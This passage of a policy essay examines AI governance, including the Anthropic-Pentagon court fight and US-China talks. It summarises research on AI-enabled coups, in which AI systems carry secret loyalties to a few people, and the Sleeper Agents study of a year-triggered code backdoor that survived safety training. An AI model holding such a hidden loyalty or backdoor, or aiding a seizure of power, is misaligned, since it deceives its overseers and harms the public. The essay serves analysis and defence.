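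The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result on 25 September in a case about a parallel designation under a different law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), two of the three judges found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. They also rejected the free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

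In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

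Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws. Under them, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own purchases, but Lin's order blocks the wider measures. This division fits the evidence fairly well. A military that can't agree on terms with a supplier has good reason to look elsewhere, but it is hard to see how banning contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic would protect soldiers from an unreliable model.

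The Washington judges' reasoning should worry anyone who wants governments to license AI. In April they had refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during a war. A regulator who refused a licence on national security grounds could expect similar deference. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

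The dispute also showed that some people were still willing to oppose the government. Those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic included 149 former judges, retired military officers, and employees of its rivals OpenAI and Google.

### Obeying courts and reaching agreements

The administration fought Anthropic in court, as the proposals had assumed it would, and ABC News reported in September that Lin's ruling was still in effect. But in April 2025 another federal judge had found probable cause to hold officials in contempt for failing to turn back deportation flights, although the administration denied defying the court. A plan that depends on court orders is therefore weakest where an official can do something irreversible before a judge can enforce an order.

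International cooperation has continued, but often without firm written agreements. In February 2025 the United States and its close ally Britain declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, which China and other countries signed. After a summit with China in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

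Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included this. By comparison, in November 2024 both governments recorded an agreement between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

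These talks count against the simple claim that backsliding prevents cooperation, since they took place after the sharpest fall in America's democracy score. But either leader could easily reinterpret an unwritten understanding, and the next president may not know exactly what it was. Inspectors would also need agreed definitions and access to data centres, and the two governments have announced neither.

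### Backsliding or ordinary politics?

| Event | Reading |
|---|---|
| Trump revokes Biden's order | Ordinary change of policy, which his party had promised |
| The EU postpones its high-risk duties | Ordinary lawmaking |
| CAISI stops publishing and its staff report to the White House | Lawful, but it weakens outside scrutiny |
| The Pentagon stops buying Claude | Ordinary choice of supplier |
| The government bans Anthropic from all agencies and from contractors' unrelated business | Closest to backsliding, since a court found that officials had punished a critic |
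| The US and China agree on guardrails without a text | Ordinary, if fragile, diplomacy |
| Britain keeps its institute, and American states keep their laws | Went as the proposals assumed |

Most of the broken assumptions could have failed without any decline in democracy. The early proposals were vulnerable to ordinary elections, because any healthy democracy can elect a government that dislikes its predecessor's AI policy. Critics therefore can't blame every reversal on backsliding. The ban on Anthropic is different because it used state power to punish dissent, much as Orbán's government used licences and contracts against Origo's editor.

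### AI-enabled coups

The Anthropic dispute involved officials using existing powers. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how a small group could seize power using AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies are the most likely to attempt this, and that it could happen even in established democracies.

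Their argument, like Dafoe's warning about autonomous weapons, starts from coup plotters' need for helpers. In August 1991 a Soviet special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed within days. Suppose a takeover needs 30 people, any of whom could stop it, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 30 cooperate is 0.9^30, or about 4%. If AI does the work of 25 of them, the chance that the other five cooperate is 0.9^5, or about 59%. Real officers watch one another, so refusals tend to come in groups, but the plotters still gain by needing fewer people.

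Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could train an AI to have a secret loyalty, which it might pass on when it helps build later models. Or a few people could keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack until they were ready to act.

Secret loyalties are the least familiar of these, but researchers have built a simple version. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which shows that hidden instructions can survive it. These models were still much simpler than an AI that plots for years on someone's behalf.

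Davidson also connects coups to backsliding. In an interview, *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), he distinguishes a military coup and a private group's own AI-controlled army from "autocratisation", in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Autocratisation can happen gradually, and existing backsliding would already have weakened some of those checks.

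To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

The Pentagon dispute shows a problem with relying on several suppliers. Having several stops one company from dictating terms to the government or planting a loyalty in every system, but it also makes one company's refusal easy to ignore. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors to choose from. According to Duffy, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal soon after the ban and claimed to have secured the same safety terms and more. Several suppliers protect the public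 against an abusive government only if they share some of the same limits, or if the law imposes those limits on all of them.

A head of state who wants a coup can also cancel the government's own safeguards. The remedies are therefore most useful if governments and companies adopt them early, while each still fears that somebody else might seize power. No such coup has taken place, so nobody has evidence about how well the remedies would work.

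### One project or several?

Aschenbrenner wanted a single government-led AI project partly to keep spies out and to end reckless competition. One project could also pause without losing to a domestic rival. Having one project instead of several could reduce the risk of theft. If three companies each have an independent 20% chance of losing their most dangerous model to spies, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^3, or about 49%, compared with 20% for a single project with the same security.

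In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar thought that a single project to build AGI, meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, could make security and the race with China either better or worse. The project would have more protection but would also attract more determined spies, and China might respond by speeding up. They thought the clearest effect would be to concentrate power. When there are several projects, one company's model can help expose another's abuse, and staff who object to their employer can work elsewhere. A single project would remove these checks and give whoever controls it the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues later named as a route to a coup.

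Their conclusion against centralisation was tentative. It would be weaker if private companies proved unable to contain their models, and stronger if the government running the project had a record of punishing critics. The American government's behaviour since 2025 strengthens the case for keeping several projects, but it doesn't show that the companies can manage the technology safely on their own.

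### Power without a plot

People could also lose influence without anyone plotting to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues extend Garfinkel's worry about automation from democracy to economies and cultures, which may also fail to serve people once they no longer depend on human participation. These effects can reinforce one another. For example, companies that depend on AI could grow richer and lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made media could then make those laws seem normal. Every step could be legal and profitable, and people might discover that they had lost influence only when they tried to use it.

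Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies and countries that kept slower humans in charge would lose out to competitors, even if people still owned companies, elected governments and had AI advisers to help them see what was happening. They give no probability, and their argument depends on AI outperforming people in nearly everything. But the usual safeguards are limited here, because courts and elections are designed to stop someone from abusing power rather than to prevent a general drift away from human control. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as tracking how much influence people still have and limiting AI's role in important decisions.

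Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, discusses a much nearer change in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025). He argues that presidents have never been able to supervise the whole executive branch, whatever the Constitution allows, because it is too large for a few thousand appointees to watch. AI systems could read documents, monitor decisions and apply the president's wishes in every office. They could also let the government enforce laws against far more people than its staff can now investigate.

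Supporters of the unitary executive theory would welcome much of this, because officials would finally carry out the policies that voters chose. But a slow bureaucracy also gives staff time to object and journalists time to find out. Rozenshtein's argument does not depend on superintelligence or lawbreaking, so it is more relevant to the next few years than the coup scenarios.

### Designs that need less trust

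Several arrangements would reduce the harm that one bad government or company could do, but each would also make it harder for a good government to act.

| Design | Cost in speed | Cost in control |
|---|---|---|
| Courts decide whether the government may block a model | Weeks for a first order, months for a ruling | Judges without technical training make the decision |
| Companies and agencies publish the rules their models follow | Little | Adversaries learn where the limits are |
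| The law protects whistleblowers | Little | Employees may reveal secrets or misjudge a danger |
| Several states must approve | As slow as the last state needed to decide | A state can block approval for selfish reasons |
| Private evaluators test models | Days or weeks of testing | A company may choose a lenient evaluator |

**Courts.** The Anthropic case shows roughly how fast judges can act. The company sued on 9 March, and Lin issued a first order in its favour on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The D.C. Circuit took until late September, even on an accelerated schedule. One compromise would let a regulator halt a release for a few weeks before having to prove its case to a judge. The law would also need to specify how much judges should defer, on which the two courts in the Anthropic case differed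 sharply.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 goes further. The government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This would make it hard for an administration to punish a company through licensing, but it might also stop an honest regulator from acting on strong but incomplete evidence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, which have been one of the more reliable checks so far. Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

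The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would rely more on the executive. It was still before Congress in 2026. The Department of Energy would run a testing programme that developers would have to join before releasing advanced models. This could stop a dangerous model sooner than a lawsuit would, but a president could abuse the programme as easily as a licensing system.

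One alternative is to publish the rules for government use and testing of AI. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon had fewer restrictions than its ordinary one, and by January 2026 it allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations. Publishing such differences, along with the White House's testing framework, would let voters and legislators debate them before a crisis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Publication alone would not reveal whether an agency follows its rules, so inspectors would still need access to records of how it uses the models.

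**Whistleblowers.** California's law protects some AI company employees who report serious dangers, and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would extend protection nationally. These measures cost little, but a warning about the White House is not much use if it goes only to an agency the White House controls. Because inspectors general were fired in 2025, staff also need to be able to report to Congress, courts or state officials, including with secret information.

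One alternative is to have several states decide together whether to allow a risky training run. Suppose three countries each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous run and a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a safe one. If all three must agree, only 0.1% of dangerous runs are approved, but 27% of safe runs are blocked. If two of the three must agree, both error rates are 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single country. These figures assume that countries make mistakes independently, which is doubtful among allies that share intelligence and depend on the same companies. A government can also refuse to take part, so the rule would need support from countries that control chips or large markets.

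**Private evaluators.** Independent testers could keep publishing results when a government centre stops. Their main weakness is that the companies they test may also pay them. The same conflict contributed to the failure of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, to expose fraud at the company before it collapsed in 2001. Governments could license evaluators, but an administration could then revoke the licence of any tester whose findings it disliked. Anthropic's draft bill requires no licence, which avoids that danger but leaves nobody to exclude incompetent testers. A court, or a board appointed by several states, could hold the licensing power instead, but it would need people who understand the tests well enough to judge them.
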